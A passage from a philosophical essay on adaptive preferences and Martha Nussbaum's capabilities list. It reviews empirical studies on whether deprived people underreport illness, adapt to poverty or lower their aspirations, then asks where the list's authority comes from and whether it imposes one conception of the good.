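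Begon's distinction between a person's good and her entitlements often lets us avoid having to diagnose adaptation. A town council can build a woman a ramp to the library without first finding out whether she has lost interest in the library because she adapted. Capability theorists should use this distinction wherever they can, because it is much easier to establish that a building has steps than that someone's indifference to it results from deprivation.

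But Nussbaum's list includes good health, and a person with a lasting impairment might never reach the threshold for it, however well her society treated her. If she says she is doing fine, a defender of the list can't simply reply that she has adapted. He has to show that her impairment is bad for her, or interpret the threshold so that she can reach it, perhaps by basing it on the treatment and support available to her.

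### Do people notice that they are ill?

Philosophers can settle what adaptation is without knowing how often it happens. We need data to find that out, and Sen relied mostly on what people in India say about their health.

Sen's oldest example comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen noticed that nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only two or three in a hundred widows did. The widows were probably not that much healthier, and Sen concluded that they had learned not to think of their own health as something to complain about.

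That may be right, but he compared what different people said at one time, so he could not show that any particular widow had once minded her poor health and then stopped minding. Some widows may have felt as ill as the men and thought it improper to tell an interviewer.

Sen's later example, in *Health* (2002), compares whole Indian states. Kerala had a life expectancy of about 74 years and nearly all its young people could read, yet its people reported far more illness than those of any other Indian state. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor schools and poor medical care, but some of the lowest rates of reported illness. The contrast remained when Sen compared people of the same age. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. If we went by these reports alone, we would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala and Kerala healthier than the United States.

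Sen thinks people's own reports have some value. He says that an outside observer cannot sensibly tell someone who feels no pain that she is in pain. But he argues that people who grow up with a lot of disease and few doctors may regard preventable symptoms as normal.

Kerala has kept its position. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives the number of people per thousand who reported an illness in four national surveys:

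| | 1995 | 2004 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 112 | 266 | 370 | 294 |
| India | 56 | 95 | 106 | 79 |

The rate in Kerala more than tripled between 1995 and 2014. An ageing population and changes in the surveys may explain part of the increase, but people who see doctors more often also learn of more illnesses.

Comparisons between individuals have given different results. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, used four measures of self-reported ill health in India. On all four, people with no education reported more illness than the most educated. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports.

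Their result does not show that poor people notice all their illnesses. Suppose that 40 in every 100 people without schooling are ill and half of those 40 know it, while 15 in every 100 graduates are ill and all of them know it. For every 100 people in each group, those without schooling will report 20 cases and the graduates 15. The reports would correctly show that people without schooling are ill more often, but would miss half of their illness. Still, Subramanian and colleagues give us reason to doubt that self-reports generally make the worst-off look healthiest, as they did in Sen's comparison of states.

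It is better to compare what people say about their health with a medical test. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers about hypertension and lung disease with tests of the same people. The self-reports substantially understated how common both diseases were. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used 1995–96 data on objective signs of disability and illness and on people's ratings of their own health. They found that the region where older women lived generally had a significant effect on how they perceived their health.

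A more recent study, *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), seems at first to contradict all this. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues interviewed 2,311 adults in five Indian states. The interviewers described a health problem, such as severe difficulty in walking, and asked each person to choose between ten years with the problem and some shorter time in perfect health. If someone thought ten years with the problem was worth the same as seven healthy years, the problem scored 0.7. Each person valued ten such descriptions.

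Poor and rich people gave these problems similar scores, whereas we might expect higher scores from poor people if they had got used to bad health. The average score was 0.152 among the poorest fifth and 0.161 among the richest, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Scores also did not differ significantly between people who could read and people who couldn't. People with a chronic illness gave scores about 0.05 lower than healthy people, after allowing for other differences, so they did not seem to have learned to treat illness as less serious either.

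Jyani and colleagues found that rich and poor people dislike the same health problem about equally once an interviewer has described it to them. Their conclusion that self-reported illness directly reflects people's actual health goes too far, because a man may think breathlessness is terrible and still not realise that his own breathlessness is a disease. They also excluded 301 interviews at the request of respondents who had not understood the task, some of whom may have been the people with the least schooling.

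Together, the Indian studies give fairly good evidence that people with little access to medicine overlook some of their illnesses. This is a reason not to rely on self-reports when planning health care. But people overlook these illnesses mostly out of ignorance. A woman who doesn't know that she has high blood pressure, for example, has not come to prefer having it, so neither Elster nor Khader would call this an adaptive preference.

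### Do people get used to being poor?

Studies that follow the same people for years come closer to testing Sen's claim about contentment. In 2005, the social policy researcher Tania Burchardt used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare people with the same income but different income histories.

Imagine three people who each have £20,000 a year. One used to have £30,000, one has always had £20,000, and one used to have £10,000. Burchardt compared people like these and found that, over a longer period, those whose income had fallen were less satisfied with their finances than those whose income had stayed the same, so they had not fully got used to the loss. Those whose income had risen were no more satisfied than those with a steady income, which suggests that they had got used to the gain. From one year to the next, however, people whose income had risen were also less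 satisfied than people with a steady income, and she found no firm evidence of adaptation over so short a time.

Burchardt argues that if people get used to gains more easily than to losses, satisfaction is a flawed measure for judging inequality because it hides differences in how people's lives have gone. But these results give less support than one might expect to Sen's worry about people who get used to having little.

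The most thorough test is Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi's *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2014), which used a German survey that interviewed almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012, usually for several years each. Every year, respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The researchers counted someone as poor if her household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

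They began with the size of the effect. By comparing each person with herself in other years, they estimated that poverty lowers life satisfaction by

0.138 + 0.429 × d

where d is the fraction by which her income falls short of the poverty line. For someone only just below the line, d is almost zero and the drop is about 0.14 points. For someone with half the poverty-line income, d is 0.5 and the drop is about 0.35 points, roughly as large as the drop that follows a separation.

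They then looked at 8,115 cases in which a person became poor for the first time during the survey. If people adapt, the drop in satisfaction should shrink the longer they stay poor, but it didn't. Satisfaction was generally about 0.2 to 0.3 points below its earlier level in the first year of poverty and remained about that far below after several years. Women who had been poor for five years or more did recover somewhat, but this came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and widowhood may explain it. Devi, whose satisfaction rose from 3 to 8, would have been a very unusual respondent.

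The researchers tested whether something else could explain the result. People who escape poverty quickly may differ from those who don't, so the researchers excluded shorter spells of poverty and found the same pattern. They also checked whether people were becoming poorer while they got used to being poor, which could have hidden the adaptation, but this did not explain the result. Using a different poverty line also changed little.

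This is strong evidence against the idea that people can get used to anything. It also fits what we know about other events. In an earlier analysis of German panel data, Clark, Diener and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. Another team used the same survey as the poverty study and found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years, but relatively few of those changes would have taken anyone into poverty.

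The poverty study had to leave out people who were already poor when they joined the survey, including anyone poor since birth, because the researchers could detect adaptation only if they knew how satisfied people were before they became poor. This matters a great deal for Sen, who was writing about long-standing deprivation, where there may be no better time to remember. The researchers did find similar results for people whose fathers had different levels of education, but having a poorly educated father in Germany is very different from growing up in a village without clean water, so the findings can't be applied to Meena.

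### Do deprived people aim lower?

People can be thoroughly dissatisfied and still not try for anything better, so what they aim for is worth examining as well as how they feel.

Burchardt (2009), in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in that year. At sixteen, they had answered questions about the education and work they hoped for. Burchardt compared their answers with their social and economic backgrounds, including whether their families had had money troubles or bad housing, and found that their aspirations depended on those backgrounds. Even among those able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay.

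This is close to the comparison that Khader's definition calls for, because the young people had similar options but different childhoods. It also raises a difficulty for capability theorists, who normally assume that an adult who passes up an opportunity has made a free choice that they should respect. Robeyns points out that someone with adaptive preferences may not believe that an opportunity is open to her, or may think that she ought not to take it. A researcher who looked only at what was available to the sixteen-year-olds would record the same capability for all of them and miss how poverty had affected their choices.

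Burchardt proposes assessing two capability sets, the one in which people form their goals and the one in which they pursue them. A sixteen-year-old girl may have a good college nearby but have grown up without the opportunities that would have led her to consider it. The addition seems sensible, though it makes an already difficult measurement harder.

Low aspirations in youth may have lasting consequences. Researchers writing for What Works Wellbeing, which collects evidence on wellbeing in Britain, studied a cohort born in 1958 and found that its members' aspirations were already unequal when they were young and predicted their later education and jobs. The researchers think low aspirations can hold people back in addition to any lack of money or ability.

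But neither cohort study shows that the young people had adapted in the sense that worries Sen. A boy from a poor family who leaves school at sixteen may badly want to stay but know that his mother needs his wages. This would be one of Khader's trade-offs, and a regression that links poor backgrounds to early leaving would look the same whether such boys had adapted or made a trade-off. Robeyns also doubts that statistical methods can always correct for adaptation, even when researchers have found it. Somebody would have to talk to the boy to find out what he really wants, and Khader's proposals for dealing with adaptive preferences start from such conversations.

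### How common is adaptation?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many deprived people have adapted to their circumstances. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies in 2009. He found only "limited support" for the adaptation argument and thought the evidence could be hard to interpret. Later studies give little reason to disagree with him.

The answer seems to depend on the kind of deprivation. People who lack medical care and schooling often fail to recognise their own illnesses. Young people from poor homes tend to aim lower in education and work, though we can't tell how many have stopped wanting more and how many are being realistic. People who fall into poverty in a rich country mostly keep minding it for as long as researchers have been able to follow them.

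We have mainly case studies of people born into severe deprivation and of women brought up to accept a subordinate place. Khader describes several groups of women whose preferences fit her definition, and there are very likely others. But Baber's reading of Nussbaum's cases shows how easily an observer can mistake resignation for approval.

So capability theorists can say that adaptation happens, which is all their argument needs, but not that it is the normal condition of the poor. When a poor woman says she is content, or does not want something on the list, the evidence does not justify assuming that she has adapted. To find out how often people like Meena have adapted, researchers would need to interview them before a school or clinic opened nearby, and again some years after they gained access to it.

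## Where does Nussbaum's list get its authority, if not from the people it judges?

Nussbaum can't defend her list by saying that anyone who rejects an item on it has adapted, so she needs other reasons for thinking that the items matter. She offers several, but most of them appeal at some point to what people think. This raises the question of how much the list depends on people's approval, and on whose.

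### Three strengths of independence

Suppose a standard implies that Meena, who has never wanted to learn to read, ought to have the chance. Its verdict might be independent of what people think in three ways, each stronger than the one before:

1. Independence from present satisfaction: the verdict stands although Meena is content as she is.
2. Independence from considered judgement: the verdict would stand even if Meena and people like her had learned about the alternatives, thought the matter over without fear, and concluded that reading was worthless to them.
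3. Independence from all judgement: the verdict would stand even if nobody anywhere, however well informed, would ever agree with it. Most people think of arithmetic in this way, since 17 would be a prime number even if nobody could count.

The argument from adaptation requires only that the list be independent of people's present satisfaction. It leaves open what would follow if Devi and everyone else had thought hard about food and decided against it.

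A standard can also overrule one person's considered judgement and still depend on the considered judgement of people in general. A court may convict a man who sincerely thinks the law is wrong, even though the law gets its authority from a vote he took part in.

Nussbaum rejects "platonism", which would make her list's authority independent of all judgement. She thinks politics comes from people and what matters to them, "not from heavenly norms". It remains unclear how much independence from considered judgement she can claim for the list.

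### A life worthy of human dignity

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) starts from the idea that some living conditions give people a life worthy of their human dignity and others don't. She holds that people in bad conditions keep their dignity, but she compares it to an unpaid promissory note. A capability belongs on the list if a life without it would not be worthy of human dignity.

Policies based on dignity can differ from policies based on satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without much schooling. Yet the court cases that opened public schools to them relied at important points on dignity, and Nussbaum thinks that a school that fails to develop the mind of a child with Down syndrome does not treat her as her dignity requires. So this part of the justification does not depend on whether people are satisfied now.

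It is harder to say what dignity requires. A landowner may sincerely believe that a life worthy of a woman's dignity is one in which she never has to leave the house to work. Nussbaum would answer that women and men have equal dignity, but she assumes this equality at the start and expects its fit with the rest of the theory to confirm it later. She admits that the notion of dignity is "by no means utterly clear" and that treating it as a self-evident foundation would be a mistake. In her view, the political principles themselves help explain what dignity means.

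Claassen and Düwell, who compare Nussbaum's theory with that of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, argue that the idea of a dignified human life can't serve as the criterion for her list. They are right if a criterion has to be something we can apply before we know what is on the list. We can't use dignity to decide what belongs there if we need the list to know what dignity requires. Nussbaum could reply that she never meant dignity to determine the list on its own, because she thinks the parts of her theory support one another. But then the list's authority depends on how well those parts fit together and on who decides whether they do.

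### "Ethical from the start"

Nussbaum's approach is "evaluative and ethical from the start", because human beings are born able to develop all sorts of capacities and we have to judge which are worth developing. She therefore refuses to derive her list from human biology, although that would be one way to make it independent of people's opinions, since they need protein whether or not they think so.

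Adam Smith wrote that lack of education leaves a person "mutilated and deformed". Nussbaum points out that we wouldn't say this of a child whose upbringing had starved her capacity for cruelty, even if cruelty is part of human nature. We also wouldn't say it of a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head, because that ability, though harmless and probably within our nature, isn't very important.

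These examples are convincing, and they show why a list of natural human abilities would be no use as a list of entitlements. But they also show that her list can't get its authority from biology. We can learn from facts about human nature what people can become and what they will find difficult, but somebody still has to choose among the possibilities.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nussbaum makes that choice using a method from the political philosopher John Rawls. We compare our general principles with our firmest judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict we change one or the other until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. For example, we may like the principle that a government should give money to whoever is least satisfied, but it gives Devi nothing in year 6. Most of us will drop the principle rather than accept that outcome.

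Some judgements are so firm that we treat them as "fixed points", though even these are open to revision. We also have to compare our theory with its rivals to see which fits best. Nussbaum describes her case for the list as a first step in this process, and she isn't sure that anyone will ever complete it.

The method doesn't treat a person's present satisfaction as decisive, but it must work from considered judgements, initially those of Nussbaum and her readers. People who started from other fixed points might follow the method faithfully and reach different conclusions. The sect that believes marriage is part of basic flourishing, for example, could reach its own equilibrium.

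### Bodily integrity within marriage

Nussbaum says that for many centuries people did not understand that a woman's right to refuse her husband sex was an essential part of bodily integrity. Imagine a country where this is still so, and where hardly anyone objects, including the wives. An argument for protecting them might go like this:

1. People there already believe that a stranger who forces a woman to have sex does her a grave wrong, and that women are equal citizens. They also believe that a husband is entitled to sex.
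2. What makes the stranger's act so wrong seems to be what he does to the woman, and her husband can do the same to her. So they have to explain what difference marriage makes.
3. A wife who can't refuse sex can't decide when to become pregnant. She may be injured, live in fear, and find it harder to keep a job. The husband's entitlement therefore also threatens her health, her emotional life and her equal standing.
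4. They can keep the entitlement only by giving up a good deal else that they believe, so they should give up the entitlement.

Nussbaum supplies the outline of step 3. She thinks a vague appeal to dignity can't settle such a question, and that we have to show in detail how the proposed right is connected with others. She also holds that the quality of the argument matters rather than the number of its supporters, because injustice may have distorted existing preferences, so the argument would be just as good if every wife in the country said she didn't mind.

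But the argument would not persuade someone who rejects step 1. A man who denies that women are equal citizens, and who thinks that rape is wrong because it injures a woman's father or husband, can still accept the husband's entitlement without contradicting himself. The argument shows that people who hold some of our considered judgements ought to accept another one. Reformers often argue this way, and with good reason, but the conclusion has no more authority than the judgements it is based on.

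Nussbaum offers less argument for including play. She points to the "double day" of women who do a paid job and then all the housework, which leaves them little chance of political activity, friendship or good health. That would show only that leisure is useful for obtaining other things on the list. She adds that play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile, but leaves readers to judge that claim without further argument.

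### Informed desire

A reader may still worry that these are just the intuitions of an American professor. It would help if others shared them, and Nussbaum thinks it important that people from many cultures would choose the list when free from intimidation and able to criticise tradition. She gives this "informed desire" a supporting role. Agreement is evidence that the list is broadly right, and it suggests that a constitution based on the list would last. She also thinks we owe it to people to consult them, because she regards desire as an intelligent part of a person rather than a blind push.

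Her best evidence is that people who have gained these capabilities rarely want to lose them. Some women do return to the veil or to life at home, but this changes their functioning and leaves their capabilities intact. Nussbaum discusses Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted having given up the veil yet strongly opposed a campaign to make all Pakistani women wear it. According to Nussbaum, a real counterexample would be a group of women who had enjoyed the full range of capabilities and then chose, with full information and without intimidation, to deny them to all women.

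Nussbaum considers the case of Iran, where some women who had lived more freely seem to have campaigned for general restrictions. She answers that they are extremely unlikely to have foreseen and wanted such a repressive regime, which may well be true. Her further claim that the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities is less convincing, since the Islamic Republic had already lasted about twenty years when she wrote.

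Nussbaum has changed the list in response to what women told her. Early versions included little about property, which she associated with American libertarians, until women in India convinced her that owning some in their own names mattered a great deal to them. Informed people still disagree about the item on living with other species. Scandinavian participants in her project thought no life could be truly human without it, while some South Asian participants thought it a romantic distraction from human suffering. Nussbaum has kept the item but says that the disagreement should lower our confidence in it.

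This alone would not make the list depend on anyone's judgement. The age of the Earth doesn't depend on the evidence that makes geologists confident about it. Likewise, if informed desire were only evidence about which capabilities are good, the list might still be independent of considered judgement. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon takes roughly this view of desire. He thinks it may point us towards what is good, but we need other grounds for believing that something is good.

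Nussbaum goes further than Scanlon. She says that, for political purposes, people's desires are part of what makes the capabilities good. If, over a long period, the vast majority of people did not desire them, we might still have some arguments that they were good for people, but "one very important political reason would be lost". The list would then lose some, but not all, of its authority.

### Overlapping consensus

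In the late 1990s Nussbaum made what she called "a major change" in how she understood her project. As Terlazzo recounts, she began to present the list as something that citizens with many different conceptions of the good could all endorse. This is what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus: agreement on political principles among people who disagree about what makes life worth living. A Catholic might support bodily integrity because God made the body, and an atheist because it is the only body she will ever have. (Whether the list really is neutral enough for this is a separate question.)

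When Nussbaum asks what women want for themselves, she can listen mainly to women. A consensus also needs their husbands' agreement, and she illustrates the difficulty of getting it with "Haimanti", a story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore. A young man loves and respects his educated wife, Haimanti. His family mistreats her until she falls ill, and a doctor says that she must get away from them. Her husband could take her away, but his father shouts at him and he does nothing. She soon dies. He knows the facts and sees exactly how badly he has behaved, but he thinks that ages of tradition are as much a part of him as his love. Nussbaum concludes that, in their dealings with others, some people are their adaptive habits, with no better self for reflection to uncover.

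Nussbaum therefore expects that in the first generation some powerful people will accept the list only as a truce. She doesn't think this undermines the list, because Haimanti's own wishes are the most relevant and stability is a long-term matter. It would be a problem if men could not learn, over several generations, to endorse a constitution that treats women as equals. She thinks the Nordic countries' experience shows that they can.

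The overlapping consensus is mostly a prediction, so it can't give the list much authority now. The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling, because a state that followed the list would educate the citizens who later endorsed it. Nussbaum raises this objection herself, saying that it seems any political scheme could justify itself by pointing to desires it had formed.

Nussbaum replies that the human personality has a structure of its own, which culture influences but does not create. She quotes the ancient Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry person that he is not hungry. In her view, the desires for food, health, security, mobility and the use of reason are relatively permanent, and culture can blunt them but not remove them.

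This argument is persuasive about food but much less so about reason, at least if reasoning means criticising the traditions one grew up with, because many people don't seem to feel the lack of it. Nussbaum also admits that aggression belongs to the same permanent structure. So the permanence of a desire doesn't prove that politics should support it, and we again have to judge which desires are good.

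### Who decides which judgements are informed?

The philosopher Alison Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. The worry is that Nussbaum's method lets the theorist decide which judgements count as informed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* summarises Jaggar as objecting that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. Some of that power is presumably Nussbaum's own, since she chooses whom to interview and how to interpret their answers.

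Suppose a theorist asks 100 women whether a say in politics matters to them, and 50 say yes and 50 say no. She sets aside 40 women who have had no schooling or are afraid of their husbands, 35 of whom had said no. Of the remaining 60, 45 say yes, so support has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. She then decides that the 15 who still say no must be under subtler pressure, and sets them aside too. Support is now 100 per cent, but no answer the women could have given would have counted against the list.

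Nussbaum's treatment of the Iranian campaigners comes uncomfortably close to this last step. She is probably right about what they failed to foresee, but few campaigners foresee all the results of their campaigns, and she does not expect the same foresight from women who campaign for rights.

She could reply that nobody has a method free of values. Richard Brandt, one of the utilitarians who wanted to count only corrected preferences, proposed a "cognitive psychotherapy". People would reflect repeatedly on the facts, without evaluative language or pressure from authority, and we would count the desires that survived. Brandt expected this to remove prejudices against garbage collecting and against marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum answers that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and love free speech, so a therapy that removed everything learned this way would remove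 too much. Brandt got the results he wanted by relying on liberal values he had not acknowledged.

This shows that demanding a neutral procedure would be unreasonable, but not that Nussbaum should be the one to choose the values. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* draws three tests for a global ethic from Jaggar's criticism, and argues that Nussbaum's reliance on intuition and her use of procedure both fail them. It proposes using discourse ethics to justify the capabilities instead. In discourse ethics, developed largely by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in free and open argument.

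Nussbaum reads Habermas as holding that women's rights against abuse must be justified as preconditions of political participation, and she thinks this gets the order of justification wrong. She trusts our intuitions about the central capabilities at least as much as our intuitions about what makes a procedure good. This seems right about domestic violence, since we are surer that a man shouldn't beat his wife than we are of any theory of debate. Discourse ethics also faces Jaggar's question, because someone still has to say when an argument is free and open enough to count.

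A better reply would be to set conditions for informed judgement before hearing the answers, and to choose ones that a critic of the list could check. They might include whether the woman can read, has enough to eat, has met women who live differently, and can speak without her husband in the room. In the example, such conditions would justify setting aside the 40 women, but not the 15, when deciding what counts as informed support. They would justify setting aside neither group when deciding who has a claim to anything. Nussbaum can add that she conceded the point about property, so women's answers can count against her view.

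This reply does not fully protect practical reason, the sixth item on the list. Nussbaum conceded in 2001 that this item is a normative notion rather than a description of how people reason. She also uses critical reflection to decide whose judgement is informed, since she wants people to judge in conditions that encourage them to criticise tradition.

A well-educated nun who has worked for years outside the convent might believe that people should accept the Church's teaching without scrutinizing it themselves. If Nussbaum discounts her as insufficiently critical, nobody's rejection of the ideal of critical reasoning can count as evidence against it. Terlazzo similarly argues that Nussbaum can't appeal to the list's content to decide which conceptions of the good are reasonable without begging the question against those who disagree with it.

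Nussbaum should count the nun's judgement. Doing so doesn't threaten her list, because the list requires only that the nun be able to reflect critically on her life, and the nun may well agree that other people should have that choice. If she doesn't agree, Nussbaum has to argue with her. Jaggar's criticism is therefore a good one wherever Nussbaum infers from someone's answer alone that they lack information, but it doesn't show that Nussbaum could never distinguish an informed judgement from an uninformed one.

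### What if everyone has adapted?

Nussbaum's list does not depend on people's present satisfaction, and the result of applying it to any one person does not depend on that person's considered judgement. But the list's authority depends partly on the considered judgement of people in general, so it matters how many of them have adapted to their circumstances.

| Who has adapted? | Who can still argue for the list? | What informed desire supports it? | Is a consensus on it possible? |
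|---|---|---|---|
| One woman | Almost anyone | That of other women | Yes |
| Most people in one country | Dissenters and foreigners | That of people elsewhere, and of people who have lived both ways | Not there, perhaps for generations |
| Everyone | Nobody who finds the argument convincing | Only what earlier people recorded | Not unless people change again |

On the case in the last row, Nussbaum writes that even if we could engineer people to adapt reliably to a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is good or right. The bare fact that human beings lacked such important things "should be enough for us". It may well be enough for us, since nobody has engineered us in this way, but the adapted population would see nothing wrong in the same facts. A platonist could say that they were mistaken whatever anyone thought. Nussbaum can say that they would be mistaken by the considered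 judgement of people like us, and that some arguments for the list would survive, but she has already accepted that the list would have lost an important part of its political support.

This answer is good enough if the people who have adapted are ignorant, hungry or afraid, as in nearly all of Nussbaum's own cases. They don't meet her conditions for informed judgement, so we have a reason to prefer our judgement to theirs. The answer is harder to defend when a population is well read, well fed and afraid of nobody, but has lost interest in governing itself. Their judgement might be as informed as ours by any condition a critic could check. Nussbaum would then have to find something wrong with the way they came to hold it, or let their disagreement lower her confidence that political participation belongs on the list, as disagreement did for the item on other species.

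## Does a capability list impose one conception of the good?

Nussbaum hopes that Catholics, atheists and many others will one day endorse her list, each for their own reasons. They won't endorse it if it is just another view of the good life, backed by government. Several critics think it is, and call the capabilities approach perfectionist. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people prefer, and that politics may act on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionist writers generally start from an objective account of the good and build their ethics or politics on it.

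### What keeps the list open

Nussbaum relies on four features of the list to leave room for many ways of life. The best known is that the state must secure opportunities, but people need not use them.

The items are also general, so different countries can realise them differently. Nussbaum leaves it mostly to each nation's constitution to say what a capability involves and where its threshold lies, but she sets limits. She thinks votes and religious liberty have to be equal, whereas housing may only have to be decent. A country could not, for example, give women half as many votes as men, or arrange the working week around the Christian holy day and let employers sack Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who refuse to work on Saturdays.

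The list also sets a minimum rather than describing an ideal life. Nussbaum declines to assess the overall quality of life in a society because that would require a full account of value.

Finally, she presents the list as a set of political principles that people with different beliefs can share. Whether they can share them depends partly on how well the other three features work.

### An ascetic who fasts

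A capability list requires the state only to give people the opportunity to be well nourished. A monk who eats one small meal every other day has this opportunity if he can get food whenever he wants it. If the state had to make sure that everyone was well nourished, it would have to stop him from fasting. He even needs the opportunity to eat in order to fast, because, as in Sen's example, a man with no food is starving rather than fasting.

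Sen's other distinctions also help describe what such a person is doing. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, applies them to Gandhi's "fast unto death" of 1932, a protest against untouchability and against a British plan to give untouchables separate electorates. Gandhi was poorly nourished but free to eat. He was also free to put a moral cause above his own wellbeing, and by doing so he brought about a brief rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar. Wells thinks each of these facts has some claim to matter when we evaluate the fast.

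If Gandhi had died, however, he would have lost all his capabilities, which raises the question of whether a doctor should have fed him by force. Nussbaum thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether someone may do things that destroy their own capabilities, such as taking hard drugs, and she leaves many such cases to ordinary politics. So the list neither requires the state to stop a fast to the death nor clearly protects it.

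### A nun in a closed order

Agnes enters a closed religious order at twenty-five, after university and a few years of work. She gives the order her savings, promises to obey the prioress, and never leaves the grounds. But she is not below the threshold as long as she could still own property, look for work and move about freely if she chose.

Agnes needs more than an unlocked gate to have a real opportunity to leave. By the time she is sixty, she may have no money, no pension and nobody to stay with. Nussbaum adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's argument that people must be able to count on having a capability in future. When Vasanti left her husband, she first lived on a loan from her brothers, who could have called it in at any time. A later loan from a women's organisation made her secure. If Agnes needed the prioress's goodwill to start again outside, her opportunity to leave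 would be as insecure as Vasanti's was at first. The state should therefore guarantee her a basic income if she leaves, or make the order return some of her money.

The order can accept this without changing how it prays. But suppose Agnes wants a legally enforceable vow, because she thinks a promise she can walk away from is a lesser gift to God. If Sen is right that choosing something is a different functioning from doing it without alternatives, then staying in a convent with no way out is also a distinct way of living. The list rules it out, much as nearly all capability theorists rule out voluntary slavery. Agnes may consider herself bound for life, but the police may not bring her back if she leaves. That is surely right, though it denies her something she values.

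### A community that limits schooling

In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about fourteen. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from their religion.

Nussbaum's exception for children allows a government to make them attend school. The fourth item on her list includes literacy and basic training in mathematics and science. She doesn't say that children must learn these in a state school, and she calls homeschooling an unclear case. A government can clearly step in when a community stops teaching girls at nine, but it is harder to judge a community that teaches its children well until fourteen and then wants them to work on the farm.

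The parents may say that their whole way of life is at stake. Nussbaum would answer that capabilities belong to individual people first, and that nobody should use some people as a means to the capabilities of others. Unlike Agnes, a girl who leaves school at nine has not seen something of the world and then chosen to give it up.

Even so, compulsion may not be the best way to help her. Some poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and Nussbaum reports that this nearly eliminated illiteracy there.

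Her exception for respectful treatment applies to adults too. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, which they can pay back to "purchase" respect, and humiliates those who keep it. She thinks this would be unacceptable even if some people preferred the penny, because the whole list comes from the idea of dignity. The exception binds governments, so it would not stop Agnes from kneeling to confess her faults before the other nuns.

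### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Suppose that a farming community has 100 young people, and that those who stay have just enough children to replace themselves. If schooling ends at fourteen, 95 per cent of each generation stay. If it continues until eighteen, only 80 per cent do. After three generations, the community has about 86 young people in the first case (100 × 0.95³) and 51 in the second (100 × 0.8³).

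The extra schooling makes this way of life harder to sustain than others, so its effects are not neutral. Hardly any law has neutral effects. A law may still be neutral in its justification, if the reasons for it do not assume that one way of life is better than another. Nussbaum could say that a child needs an education whether she stays on the farm or leaves.

In 2008, the political theorist Eric Nelson argued that the capabilities approach fails the neutrality requirement that Sen and Nussbaum themselves accept. Capability theorists compare their capabilities to Rawls's "primary goods", such as income and basic rights, which Rawls thought it rational to want whatever else one wants. Nelson denies that capabilities meet this test, arguing that anyone who selects certain capabilities for public support has already ranked the lives that need them above the lives that don't.

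Examples that seem to support Nelson are easy to find. A hermit who believes that temptation damages the soul may reasonably want less access to food, sex and property. A father may believe that his daughter will lose her salvation if she gets too much education. Some believers would gladly give up their leisure to live where nobody blasphemes, but the list includes only leisure. Going back to primary goods would not help much, since a friar who has vowed to be poor has no use for income. Nelson traces the problem to what capability theorists inherited from Rawls.

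Nussbaum can reply that people need only accept that it is fair to guarantee each capability to everyone, even if they don't want it for themselves. The hermit can agree that others should have access to food and still go to live in the desert. But this reply won't satisfy the father, because he objects to his daughter's education. Nussbaum has to tell him that his daughter's life is her own, which he may not believe.

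Begon proposes a more modest list, which would define capabilities as opportunities to control central areas of one's life rather than to achieve particular functionings. For example, Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, which may be worth nothing to someone with no interest in sex, but he would still want to control who touches him. Begon's list suits more people than Nussbaum's, but the father would still object to it because it gives his daughter control over central areas of her life.

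Others think a theory can be both perfectionist and neutral. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, develops "public value perfectionism" from Sen's criticism of primary goods and Rawls's idea of public reason. He argues that at least one familiar form of neutrality requires this kind of perfectionism. If he is right, calling the list perfectionist doesn't settle whether people with different beliefs can accept it, and we still have to look at the reasons for each item.

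### Why not make people healthy?

Two hypothetical towns have equally good clinics. In one, most people use them and live to eighty. In the other, nothing stops people from going, but most choose not to, and they die at sixty-five. By Nussbaum's standard, both towns have given their citizens what justice requires.

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that a capability theory should accept perfectionism and promote functionings as well as opportunities. He came to believe that something can be good for a person whether or not she views it favourably. On that view, the people of the second town are missing something valuable, and it is hard to see why their government should care only about their chances of getting it. Nussbaum reports that he has defended using government power to make people live more healthily. She herself says that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people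 slept through life and never used them.

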